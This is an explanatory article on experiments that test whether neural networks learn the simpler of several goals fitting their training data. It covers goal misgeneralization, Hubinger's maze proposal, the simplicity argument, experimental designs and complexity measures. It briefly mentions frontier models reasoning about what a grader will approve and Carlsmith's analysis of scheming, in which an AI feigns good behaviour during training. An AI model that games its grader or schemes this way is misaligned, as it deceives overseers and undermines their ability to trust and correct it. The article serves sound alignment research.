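# Experiments on whether neural networks learn the simpler of several goals that fit their training data

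## What question are these experiments meant to settle?

Training adjusts a neural network until it gives the right outputs on a set of examples or earns a high reward in a set of environments. Often more than one rule or goal would do equally well in training, and the network may learn any of them. The difference shows only on inputs where those rules or goals lead to different behaviour. According to an influential argument in AI safety, training favours the goal with the shortest description. Researchers can test this by training a small network or agent on data that fit several goals of known, differing complexity, and then testing it where those goals lead to different behaviour.

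Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the standard example in September 2019. Suppose someone trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) on small mazes by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. The agent earns reward for reaching the end of the maze, and a green arrow marks the end in every training maze. If the agent is then put in a larger maze where the arrow is not at the end, it may get lost because it only learned to handle small mazes, it may go to the end, or it may navigate competently but go to the arrow instead.

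That last outcome worried Hubinger most, because the agent keeps its skill but applies it to something its designer never asked for. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal outside training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to two 2022 papers and the underlying distinction to Paul Christiano. In 2018, Christiano separated "benign" failures, where an agent merely becomes incompetent in a new setting, from "malign" ones, where it stays competent and pursues the wrong thing.

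The candidate goals, meaning those the agent could be pursuing given its behavior in training, are "reach the end" and "reach the arrow". The training mazes are ambiguous between them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an exact definition, under which a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations in training. (A policy is a full specification of what the agent does in each situation.) Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a one-sided condition, under which a maze, or "level", fails to distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. This is enough for their purpose because they want to know whether training ever penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy. Training in a maze with the arrow at the end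 never does. The larger maze with the displaced arrow does distinguish the two goals.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to favor one candidate goal over others when the training data fits them all. Every learner has one, since the agent has to do something in the larger maze. People have inductive biases too. One reader of Hubinger's post was unsure, on seeing the large maze, whether the agent was supposed to find the arrow or the exit. The training mazes can't settle this, because the intended goal depends on what the designer wanted.

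### The simplicity argument

The maze illustrates an argument from a paper of June 2019. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had a similar toy case, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, and then meets blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Their reasoning, in outline:

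1. Many goals fit the training data.
2. Training favours simple functions over complicated ones that fit equally well.
3. Most of the goals that fit are unintended, so some unintended goal is probably simpler than the intended one.
4. The learned goal is therefore probably a simple one, and it need not be the intended one.

More than one goal can fit the same training data. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent whose goal is to press the button behaves identically to one whose goal is to light the lamp. An observer could infer from the timing that the lamp, not the button, produces the reward, but training selects agents by their behavior.

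For the second step they point to explicit penalties on a network's parameters, to limits on its size, and to evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without any such penalty. This preference, called simplicity bias, could have a large effect. A goal's description length is the number of bits needed to state it in some fixed language. If each extra bit halves the probability that training produces the goal, before the data are taken into account, then of two goals that fit the data equally well, one that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more likely ($2^{10} = 1024$). The halving is an assumption, and in real training the effect may be much weaker or absent. Hubinger and colleagues similarly use a goal's length in bits to model how easily training finds it. On that model, ruling out every simpler rival gets exponentially harder as the intended goal grows more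 complex, because the number of possible shorter descriptions roughly doubles with each bit.

A commenter on the paper soon objected to the third step, arguing that an agent in a varied environment would need different proxies for different situations and some way of trading them off. Describing all of that could easily take more bits than describing the intended goal. The respondent answered that training checks a goal on only finitely many cases, so simplicity bias would select the intended goal only if it were the simplest of all the goals that fit, which seems unlikely when there are so many. The respondent also conceded that a preference for short descriptions broadly helps against unintended goals, with caveats. I take the exchange to mean that simplicity bias can favour the proxy when few training cases distinguish it from the intended goal, and can favour the intended goal when enough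 of them do.

A small experiment can test the second step. The experimenter guarantees the first by choosing ambiguous training data. The third concerns all the goals that would fit the training data in a realistic environment, and an experiment with two or three hand-picked goals doesn't sample that range.

Even the second step has a gap, because the evidence that Hubinger and colleagues cite is about functions, meaning whole mappings from inputs to outputs, while the conclusion is about goals. A goal is at most one component of what a network computes. A network that plays a game well needs a long description even if its goal, "win the game", is short. If the bias acts on the mapping as a whole, the goal with the shorter description has no guaranteed advantage. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way the bias could still favor shorter goals. Writing out every turn of one long maze takes many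 bits, while a general path-finding procedure takes few, so pressure toward compression might produce a network that has a goal and searches for ways to reach it. In such a network, a shorter goal would shorten the whole description. But it is only a hypothesis that training produces such networks, which is a good reason to run experiments on goals directly instead of inferring the answer from work on functions.

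### Hubinger's proposal

The experiment first appears, under the name "objective unidentifiability", in Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a list of ideas he described as mostly a brain dump. He proposed training a reinforcement learning agent in an environment where several simple, obvious objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives call for different behavior. The aim was to find out under what conditions agents tend toward some objectives over others. He also suggested changing the model's inductive biases or capacity to see whether it learns a different kind of proxy. He wanted partly to know which proxies to expect and partly to persuade the many people who doubted that the problem was real.

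In a second post, dated 23 September 2019, Hubinger developed this into the experiment he most wanted someone to run, using the maze as an illustration. He hypothesized that agents would tend to favor proxies that are easier for the model to optimize, and proxies that are simpler to specify in terms of the model's input data.

Both ideas go back to the June paper, which illustrates them with human evolution. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people ended up caring about food and pain. These are easier to optimize. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing decades later. They are also simpler to specify in the brain, because food and pain relate directly to what people sense. People couldn't sense DNA, so a goal about DNA would have required an innate model of it.

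The two hypotheses are different, but in that example they favour the same proxies. Hubinger and colleagues treat short descriptions and fast computation as separate pressures with different effects. A table that lists the right action for every situation is fast to use but very long to write down, while a search procedure is short to write down but slow to run. In the maze, "green arrow" is plausibly both simple to describe and fast to compute, since it corresponds to a patch of colour in the input and an agent can head straight for it. An agent that goes to the arrow therefore wouldn't show which hypothesis is true.

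Hubinger also made a prediction about the causal link between the proxy and the reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for a clean room might come to value sweeping, which causes the room to be clean, or dirt in the dustpan, which results from cleaning. He expected the sweeping kind to appear first in experiments, because a robot that wants a full dustpan has to plan ahead and see that cleaning the room will fill it.

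Hubinger also worried about his own design, because if an experimenter deliberately constructs two reward functions that are equivalent on the training data, nobody should be very surprised when the agent generalizes according to the second. He thought this observation captured a good part of the problem, but he wanted an environment natural enough that the ambiguity didn't look planted. His first choice was a physics sandbox, with Minecraft and simple grid worlds as alternatives. He also wanted the likely proxies to be obvious enough that an experimenter could test for each.

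These two wishes conflict, because the more natural the environment, the harder it is to list the candidate goals, let alone measure how complex each one is. The triviality worry seems to me to apply only when an experiment is meant to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from ambiguous data. Planting an ambiguity doesn't trivialize a test of whether agents learn the simpler goal more often, because the equivalence of two goals in training doesn't predict which one an agent will learn.

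### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had drafted a similar proposal around the same time. He agreed with Hubinger on much, including that identical rewards by themselves prove little, but he was less optimistic about the maze. He thought the agent would probably stay competent if only the arrow were moved, but would more likely than not fail completely if the maze were also enlarged. Two of his other disagreements with Hubinger apply to this whole line of work.

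The more damaging objection is that the study may not be very useful. Shah wrote that an agent could end up with so many different objectives that ordinary training is basically bound to lead to a wrong one, and that knowing which wrong ones doesn't seem that helpful. He allowed that such a study might produce unexpected insights, but ranked it below other research.

I think this is right about a catalogue of wrong goals in toy mazes, but it is less convincing where different wrong goals call for different precautions. In the current case, a model could learn to do the task or to get the grader's approval, and both goals can earn the same reward throughout training. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will approve, without special prompting. It treats this as evidence of underlying reward-seeking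 but a poor measure of it, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. A developer in this position would want to know which goal training favours and why, as would anyone assessing Joe Carlsmith's later analysis of whether simplicity favours scheming, in which an AI pretends to behave well during training to serve its own goals.

Shah also objected to the requirement of internal search. Hubinger thought that an agent must search over options inside the network to have an objective that can fail to generalize. Shah answered that an agent can learn heuristics that look nothing like search but still carry over to new situations, and that an observer can then infer a goal from its behaviour. The June paper already used the term "behavioral objective" for a goal in this sense, as opposed to the objective that an internal search uses. According to a footnote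 there, it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

Shah and Hubinger had touched on this before, in the comments on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a forum version of one section of the paper. Shah suggested that properties that push a network toward heuristics and proxies, such as simplicity bias, make internal search less likely to arise, but make a proxy objective more likely if it does. Hubinger agreed that this was generally true, with exceptions.

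Shah's view of search is the practical one for an experiment. A distinguishing test reveals what the agent does, so a candidate goal has to be something that behaviour can reveal. This view also makes more kinds of evidence relevant. Another commenter on the maze post suggested running similar experiments with supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples and there is no agent. The candidates there are input-output rules that agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere. These rules are easier to construct and measure than goals, but drawing conclusions about goals from them requires a longer inference.

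### What a controlled version adds

Experiments with agents trained on the video game CoinRun and in other environments have since provided the kind of demonstration Hubinger asked for, showing that goal misgeneralization can happen. The theory so far also addresses only whether it can happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing levels make up a small enough share of training, then some policy is close enough to optimal in training and still pursues the proxy afterwards. They note that this characterizes the possibility of goal misgeneralization and doesn't model inductive bias. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether, or how often, training finds that policy.

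The agent that stops at the arrow may do so because "green arrow" has a shorter description than "end of the maze". But bright green may instead be easy for that particular network to pick up, whatever the length of its description (this is salience). Heading for a visible object may also take less computation than following walls, or the agent may have learned this goal by chance in that one training run. A single demonstration isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

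In a controlled version of the experiment, the experimenter keeps other factors as equal as possible and varies the complexity gap, the difference in description length between the two candidate goals. The experimenter then measures the size of complexity's effect by counting how often agents learn the simpler goal over many training runs at each gap. If each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, each extra bit of gap should double the odds in favour of the simpler goal. A weaker bias would increase the odds by less. If the odds did not change with the gap, complexity, by that measure and in that kind of network, would have made no difference to which goal the agent learned. The second step of the argument would then lose its support in that setting, regardless of how many agents had gone to the arrow.

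## How is such an experiment designed?

Such an experiment can use a single training example. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) take an unknown function $f$ with $f(3) = 6$ and ask for $f(4)$. The answer is 6 if $f$ always returns 6, 7 if it adds three, and 8 if it doubles its input. All three rules fit the training example, so if a learner consistently answers 8, the cause must be its inductive bias.

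Their general template has training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and some further inputs that the learner never trains on. Two candidate rules $C_1$ and $C_2$ qualify for the experiment if

$$C_1(x_i) = C_2(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for every } i \le n, \qquad C_1(x_j) \neq C_2(x_j) \ \text{ for some } j > n.$$

The experimenter trains a network on the first $n$ inputs, then compares its outputs on the held-out inputs with those each rule would give. Kharitonov and Chaabouni do this 100 times for each type of network, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights). One of their measures is the fraction of runs that agree perfectly with each rule.

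*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses images of simple shapes on a black background. Each image has a colour, a shape and a size, and in training these vary together, so that the first colour always comes with the first shape and the first label. The test images mix them. With three colours and three shapes, a network that relies entirely on colour still scores 33% on shape, because the two cues indicate the same label in a third of all combinations. Counting only the images where they indicate different labels avoids this.

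For agents, the matching condition is that both goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls goal-environment ambiguity. Let $U$ be the goal that training rewards, $\tilde U$ some other goal, and $S$ the set of situations (strictly, distributions over situations) that training covers. Then, for every $\sigma$ in $S$ and with $\pi$ standing for a policy,

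$$\arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[U] \;=\; \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[\tilde U].$$

To tell which goal a network has learned, the experiment must test it in a situation outside the training situations $S$, where every policy that is optimal for the goal $\tilde U$ does badly on the goal $U$. The same paper proves that if training may produce any agent that is optimal in $S$, it may produce one that pursues $\tilde U$ elsewhere. This result assumes that training doesn't favor any of these agents over the others. The experiment measures which agents real training favors, and how strongly.

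The definition compares only the goals' best policies, but an agent spends much of its training far from the best policy. Two goals with the same best policies can still give different rewards to a weaker policy, so the feedback during training could favour one goal. A stricter design avoids this by using two goals that give the same reward for everything the agent could do in training.

### An illustrative design

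The design that follows is an illustration, not a published experiment, and its numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy.

An agent enters a room with two objects. Touching the right one earns a reward of 1, touching the other earns nothing, and either touch ends the episode. Every object has eight attributes that are each on or off (striped or plain, large or small, and so on), which makes $2^8 = 256$ kinds of object. Goal A is to touch the object whose first attribute is on. Goal B is to touch the object that has an odd number of attributes on, counting only a chosen $k$ of the other seven. Computer scientists call this a parity rule. It is useful here because knowing fewer than all $k$ attributes gives no clue to the answer. If goal B were instead to touch the object that is striped, large and round, an agent could do better than chance by going to anything striped.

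The experimenter then filters the training rooms, keeping only those where one object satisfies both goals and the other satisfies neither. Of the 256 kinds of object, 64 satisfy both and 64 satisfy neither, so training rooms draw on 128 kinds. In these rooms the two goals give the same reward for any action. The other 128 kinds appear only in tests. A distinguishing room pairs one of the 64 kinds that satisfy only A with one of the 64 that satisfy only B, and the experimenter records which one the agent chooses. It also helps to leave a few of the kinds on which the goals agree out of training, because an agent that chooses correctly among those has learned something more general than a list of objects.

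For each $k$ from 1 to 7, the experimenter trains 100 agents and counts how many follow goal A in the rooms that distinguish the two goals. At $k = 1$, both goals depend on a single attribute, so they are equally simple and any preference between them must have a cause other than simplicity.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) is the closest published work to this and uses supervised learning. Its datasets contain several parity features, each in its own stretch of the input, and Paren sets the length and reliability of each one. About half the bits in a stretch determine the label and the rest are noise, so a longer feature has both more relevant bits and more positions where they could be. The illustrative design varies only the number of relevant bits.

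Exact ambiguity is harder to arrange in richer tasks. In one of the mazes used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests. Levels with three keys and ten chests are only approximately ambiguous between the goals of collecting keys and opening chests. Even a small share of levels that distinguish the goals can affect which one the network learns. In another of their mazes, the true goal was a piece of cheese and the proxy was a dish. Standard training generalized to the cheese once the two were in different places in about 1% of training levels. In their other two environments, this took around 10%. An experimenter who wants to measure inductive bias alone should therefore solve each training level under both goals and discard any where the solutions differ.

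### What the curve should look like

Naming one attribute out of eight takes 3 bits, because $2^3 = 8$. In a code that lists a goal's attributes, goal B is therefore $3(k-1)$ bits longer than goal A, ignoring the few bits needed to state how many attributes there are. Other codes would give other gaps (one that listed the attributes a goal leaves out would give short descriptions to goals with large $k$), and choosing a code is a separate problem. The design requires the experimenter to fix the code before training anything. Carlsmith attaches a similar condition to the proposal to check whether models in goal-misgeneralization studies learn simpler proxy goals, namely that researchers have some independent idea of what "simpler" means.

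Suppose that, as in the simplicity argument, each extra bit of description length $L$ halves a goal's prior probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B after training are the prior odds multiplied by a factor for how much better A fits the data. Ambiguous training data make that factor 1, so the odds are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 2^{L(B) - L(A)}.$$

A 3-bit gap gives odds of 8 to 1.

Scimeca and colleagues explain their results with an earlier theoretical bound that allows for a weaker effect. The bound says that the probability that a network computes a function $f$ is at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. The bound doesn't require $a$ to equal 1. It also limits how probable a complex function can be without guaranteeing that a given simple one is probable. The argument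 for the bound applies to networks with random weights, which may differ from trained ones.

A more flexible prediction would be

$$\log_2 \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = a\,\Delta + s,$$

where $\Delta$ is the complexity gap in bits, $a$ is the strength of the simplicity bias, and $s$ is whatever advantage A's attribute has for reasons unrelated to length. On a graph of log odds against the gap, $a$ is the slope and $s$ is the height at $k = 1$. The table shows how many of 100 runs should follow goal B on average.

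| $k$ | Gap (bits) | Full-strength bias ($a = 1$, $s = 0$) | One third of that ($a = 1/3$, $s = 0$) | Salience only ($a = 0$, $s = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 33 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.2 | 11 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.02 | 6 | 20 |
| 7 | 18 | 0.0004 | 1.5 | 20 |

If neither length nor salience mattered, the count would stay at 50 throughout.

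The last column describes a serious possibility. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated inputs from two hidden quantities. In one set of experiments, the sign of each quantity predicted the label with 90% accuracy, but one quantity had a larger amplitude in the input. Nonlinear networks relied more on the amplified quantity. In an image version, the quantities set the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard image network relied more on whichever shape was larger. The rule is equally short for both quantities, so description length can't explain the preference. An experimenter who tested only one value of $k$ could easily mistake this preference for simplicity bias.

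Salience can also produce a slope. A parity rule depends on all its attributes, so one that is hard to see makes the whole rule unreliable. If the agent misreads each attribute 10% of the time, a one-attribute goal gives the right answer on 90% of objects, but a five-attribute parity goal gives it on only about 66%, since $(1 + 0.8^5)/2 \approx 0.66$. Goal B would then fit the training data, as the agent sees it, worse than goal A, so the data would no longer be ambiguous between them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a similar problem in the maze experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Shrinking the image before the agent received it made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects before going on.

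Learning time is another rival explanation. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network relied on a low-level cue over symbols when both were equally present, and that learning the symbols alone took by far the most passes through the data. The paper suggests that the network learns whichever solution it can reach in fewer steps. Longer parity rules also take longer to learn, so a steep curve would fit this explanation too. Replacing the parity goal with "all $k$ attributes are on" could separate learning time from description length. The new goal names the same attributes and has nearly the same length, but it should be easier to learn because each attribute gives a partial clue. If goal A's advantage shrank sharply against this version, learning difficulty would be a better explanation than description length.

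Even pure memorization would favour A. If an object satisfies only goal A, switching any one of goal B's $k$ attributes turns it into a training object that earned a reward, while switching A's attribute turns it into one that didn't. Switching any other attribute gives another object that never appeared in training. A learner that copies its answer from the most similar objects it has seen would therefore have $k$ neighbours with A's answer and one with B's. If it copied one of them at random, the odds in favour of A would be 2 to 1 at $k = 2$ and 4 to 1 at $k = 4$, whereas the full-strength prior predicts 8 to 1 and 512 to 1. Finding that agents prefer A is thus weak evidence for a prior based on description length, and the shape of the curve is much more informative.

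### Controls

If no agent follows goal B at $k = 6$, perhaps none could have learned it. The experimenter can check by training agents on each goal alone, in unfiltered rooms, with the same network and the same amount of training. Scimeca and colleagues did something similar to obtain networks that followed the less popular cues, training each on a full dataset labelled by that cue. If agents fail to learn a goal in this check, they may only need more training. Paren found that, with a fixed number of training steps, giving a Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) more distinct examples could slow its learning enough to lower its final accuracy.

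Swapping the attributes controls for salience. Each of the eight is used for goal A in an equal share of the runs, while the others are rotated through goal B. If agents pursue the goal that involves stripes whether it is A or B, they are responding to the stripes. The maze experiment on colour and shape shows why this step matters. Agents trained to reach a yellow line mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

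An agent that fails to reach A's object may have a different goal or may be lost. To tell which, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on the proxy goal. The agents earned high reward in ordinary levels and high proxy reward in distinguishing ones, which lost agents would not have done. In a room with two objects, however, a wandering agent will eventually bump into one of them, and over many rooms it will look like a competent agent with no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore recorded how long each agent took. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with about 96 for random agents. They also added an invisible object and found that a competent agent stepped on it by accident in about 20% of episodes, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

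The cut-offs in such an experiment involve some judgement. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the semi-formal definition of goal misgeneralization that Lauro Langosco and colleagues proposed in 2022 requires that a goal-directed policy explain the agent's behaviour better than one without goals, and that the agent earn low reward. It doesn't formally define how low the reward must be. An experimenter can at least fix the thresholds before seeing any results.

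Unlisted rules are harder to deal with. Of the 256 parity rules that eight attributes allow, only A and B fit the filtered training rooms. But those rooms leave 128 kinds of object unseen, and any way of classifying those is compatible with training, so there are $2^{128}$ possible ways to classify the objects. Some are quite natural, such as "Touch the object that satisfies both A and B", which works perfectly in training but applies to neither object in a distinguishing room. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. None of the three accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, which suggests that the networks had also learned an unlisted rule based on something nobody had labelled.

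A longer list of candidate goals helps, though no list will cover everything. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) compares each human participant's responses with ten candidate policies. One is correct, and another follows the main rule but ignores its exceptions. Five follow wrong rules based on a single dimension, two always press the same key, and the last responds at random. The method also estimates how often a participant following each policy slips (the lapse rate), so that occasional mistakes don't rule out the right policy. The same approach would suit the rooms with objects. An agent whose behavior fits "both A and B", or a single attribute that belongs to neither goal, would then get its own category instead of being counted as a noisy follower of A.

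Experiments also need to vary the architecture and the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), because either could be the source of the bias. Hermann and colleagues found that their networks' preference for the more prominent feature grew with depth and was much weaker in linear networks. Paren found that Transformers handled noisy features better, while simpler fully connected networks handled complex features better. But Paren's Transformer also had around 35 times as many parameters, a different learning rate and more regularization. Paren chose the two sizes so that the same range of tasks would be neither trivial nor impossible for both networks, but the comparison doesn't show whether architecture alone caused the difference. Changing one thing at a time would isolate the effect of architecture.

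In the colour and shape experiment, each new random seed changed both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. With a separate seed for each, an experimenter could hold one fixed while varying the other and see whether the starting weights or the mazes determine which goal the network learns.

### How many runs are enough

Each training run counts as one data point. Testing one agent in a million rooms measures that agent's behavior very precisely but provides little evidence about what training would produce next time.

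Suppose none of 100 runs follows goal B. If B's true share is $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p \approx 0.03$. B's share is therefore below about 3% with 95% confidence, which means odds of at least 33 to 1 in favour of A, or about 5 bits. With the full-strength prior, 100 runs would include no followers of B about 21% of the time at a gap of 6 bits, and about 91% of the time at 10 bits. Once the gap exceeds about 5 bits, the experimenter can no longer estimate the size of the effect from a count of zero. Most of the full-strength column in the table is in that range.

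Finding one rare agent gives only a rough estimate of how common such agents are. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Taken at face value, one in 512 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005% to 1.1%. As base-2 log odds against such an agent, that range is about 6.5 to 14 bits. The researchers had also searched many test results for unusual agents, which makes the single count harder to interpret.

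More runs improve the chance of seeing a network that follows B, but they take more processor time. At a 10-bit gap, an experimenter would need about 3,070 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's original maze took about 40 hours of graphics-processor time per run, so 3,070 runs would take one processor about 14 years. Their simplified maze took 40 minutes per run, so the same number would take about 85 days.

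Smaller gaps between the lengths of the goals require fewer runs. With eight attributes, the gap grows in steps of 3 bits, and at full strength only $k = 2$ gives a useful count. With four attributes, naming one takes 2 bits, so goal B could be 2 or 4 bits longer than goal A. The full-strength prior would then predict that about 20 or 6 of 100 runs, respectively, follow B.

For larger gaps, the experimenter could increase the salience of goal B's attributes until the runs split evenly between the goals. The extra salience needed at each $k$ would measure how strongly agents favor the shorter goal, and every count would stay near 50 out of 100 runs, where it is informative. This is feasible at least for supervised networks, since Hermann and colleagues could adjust salience continuously in their synthetic data. The method assumes that salience and length contribute separately to the log odds,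 as in the formula above. An experimenter could test this at small gaps by checking whether the same increase in salience shifts the log odds equally at $k = 1$ and $k = 2$.

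## How is the complexity of a goal measured?

The 3 bits per attribute in the illustrative room came from one particular code. The claim that training favours the shortest goal has no definite meaning unless the code is specified. Mathematicians have a definition of complexity that makes the choice of code unimportant for long texts, but not for goals whose descriptions differ in length by only a few bits.

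### Program length and its additive constant

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If $U$ is a programming language and $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$, then

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, credit Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin with finding the idea independently in the 1960s. To apply it to a goal, write down what the goal requires in every situation. For the room with two objects that means 256 yes-or-no answers, one per kind of object. A short program prints the list for "touch the striped one", while a list of 256 coin flips almost never has a program much shorter than itself.

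The result depends on the language, but only up to a point. The invariance theorem states that for two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The shortest $U$ program for $x$ is longer than the shortest $V$ program by at most a fixed amount, because anyone can run a $V$ program in $U$ by putting a $V$ interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever $x$ is. Kolmogorov supposed in 1965 that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* nearly the same in all of them. Goals in these experiments are much shorter, so a difference of hundreds of bits could matter more.

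A toy language illustrates the effect of the constant. It has sixteen symbols, so each takes 4 bits. Eight name the attributes. Four are the connectives AND, OR, NOT and XOR. XOR means "exactly one of the two", and chaining it gives parity. The remaining four let the user define one new connective. They are DEFINE, the placeholders $p$ and $q$, and NEW, which stands for the new connective. Connectives come before the things they connect, so the language needs no brackets.

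In this language, the parity of four attributes takes four names and three XORs, which is 7 symbols or 28 bits. The goal "these six attributes are all on" takes six names and five ANDs, which is 11 symbols or 44 bits. If each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, parity is $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ times as likely as the six-attribute goal, because it is 16 bits shorter.

If we remove XOR, the language can still express both goals, because XOR means "$p$ or $q$, and not both". Writing that definition takes 9 symbols (DEFINE, AND, OR, $p$, $q$, NOT, AND, $p$, $q$), or 36 bits. Parity now takes $28 + 36 = 64$ bits, while the six-attribute goal still takes 44. The six-attribute goal is now 20 bits shorter than parity and, on the same assumption, about a million times as likely, although neither the goals nor the agent changed. An extra 36 bits would make no practical difference in a text of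 a million bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence depends on the machine used to define it. For any given sequence, there is some machine on which its complexity is minimal, according to *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, so experimenters need substitutes for it. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) traces this limit to the halting problem, which is that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop.

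### Formulas, truth tables and polynomials

The most direct substitute is to fix a small language like the toy one and count symbols. Any language will do formally. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, accept any assignment of lengths $\ell(f)$ to rules as long as

$$\sum_f 2^{-\ell(f)} \le 1,$$

which is known as the Kraft condition. It ensures that short descriptions are scarce, since at most $2^k$ rules can have a length of $k$ bits or less.

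The choice of language hardly matters for predictions on inputs drawn like the training inputs. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits $n$ random examples, and the true rule has length $\ell$, then a standard bound that Yang and colleagues use says that, with probability $1-\delta$, its error rate is at most $(\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 2.2% for a true rule of 28 bits and 4.7% for one of 64 bits, so deleting XOR from the language does that learner very little harm. But the bound doesn't cover other kinds of input, and two rules with equally good bounds can disagree on all of those. Yang and colleagues warn that changing the language can change which rule the learner selects. When the training data are ambiguous, an experimenter wants to predict what the learner will do on the inputs where the rules disagree.

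Rules with short programs can be represented by compressible networks. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, define a small language with loops and conditionals and show how to convert any program in it into a network. A program with $L$ statements and $V$ variables, whose values never exceed $B$, becomes a network that can be described in at most about $L^3 V^2 \ln B$ bits, up to a constant. This upper bound is too loose to rank two similar goals, since doubling the number of statements raises it eightfold. Their generalization theorem is also about the network with the shortest description among those that fit the data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, may find a different one.

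An experimenter who would rather not design a language can compress the rule's truth table, the list of its answers to every input. Lempel–Ziv complexity does this by cutting the table from left to right into phrases and counting them. Each phrase is the shortest one that has not occurred earlier in the table. With three attributes and the inputs in counting order (000, 001, 010 and so on), the parity table is 01101001, which splits into five phrases: 0, 1, 10, 100 and a leftover 1. The table for "the first attribute is on" is 00001111, which splits into three phrases.

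The measured complexity also depends on the order of the rows, which is a hidden part of the description language. "The middle attribute is on" gives 00110011, which has four phrases, although it is the same kind of rule as "the first attribute is on". If the inputs with an even number of attributes on come first, parity becomes 00001111 and drops to three phrases. Compression is also least reliable on short tables. A compressor gives only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the approximation improves with the length of the string. The choice of compressor is crucial for short strings, according to *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014). Longer tables soon become impractical because each added attribute doubles the number of rows, so thirty black-or-white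 pixels give about a billion.

Two further measures come from the theory of Boolean functions, which are rules that give a yes-or-no answer to yes-or-no inputs. If "on" is written as $+1$ and "off" as $-1$, every such rule equals exactly one polynomial in which no attribute is multiplied by itself. The rule's degree is the largest number of attributes multiplied together in any term. For example, the rule "both are on" is $(x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 - 1)/2$, which has degree 2. The parity of $k$ attributes is, up to sign, the single term $x_1x_2\cdots x_k$, which has degree $k$.

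A goal's sensitivity on an input is the number of attributes that would change the answer if flipped alone. Flipping any attribute changes the parity, so parity has sensitivity $k$ on every input, the highest possible. For "all $k$ are on", flipping an attribute changes the answer only when the other $k-1$ are on, so the average sensitivity over all inputs is $k/2^{k-1}$.

| Goal on three attributes | Formula with XOR (bits) | Formula without XOR (bits) | Lempel–Ziv phrases | Degree | Average sensitivity |
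|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first is on | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three are on | 20 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| An odd number are on | 20 | 56 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

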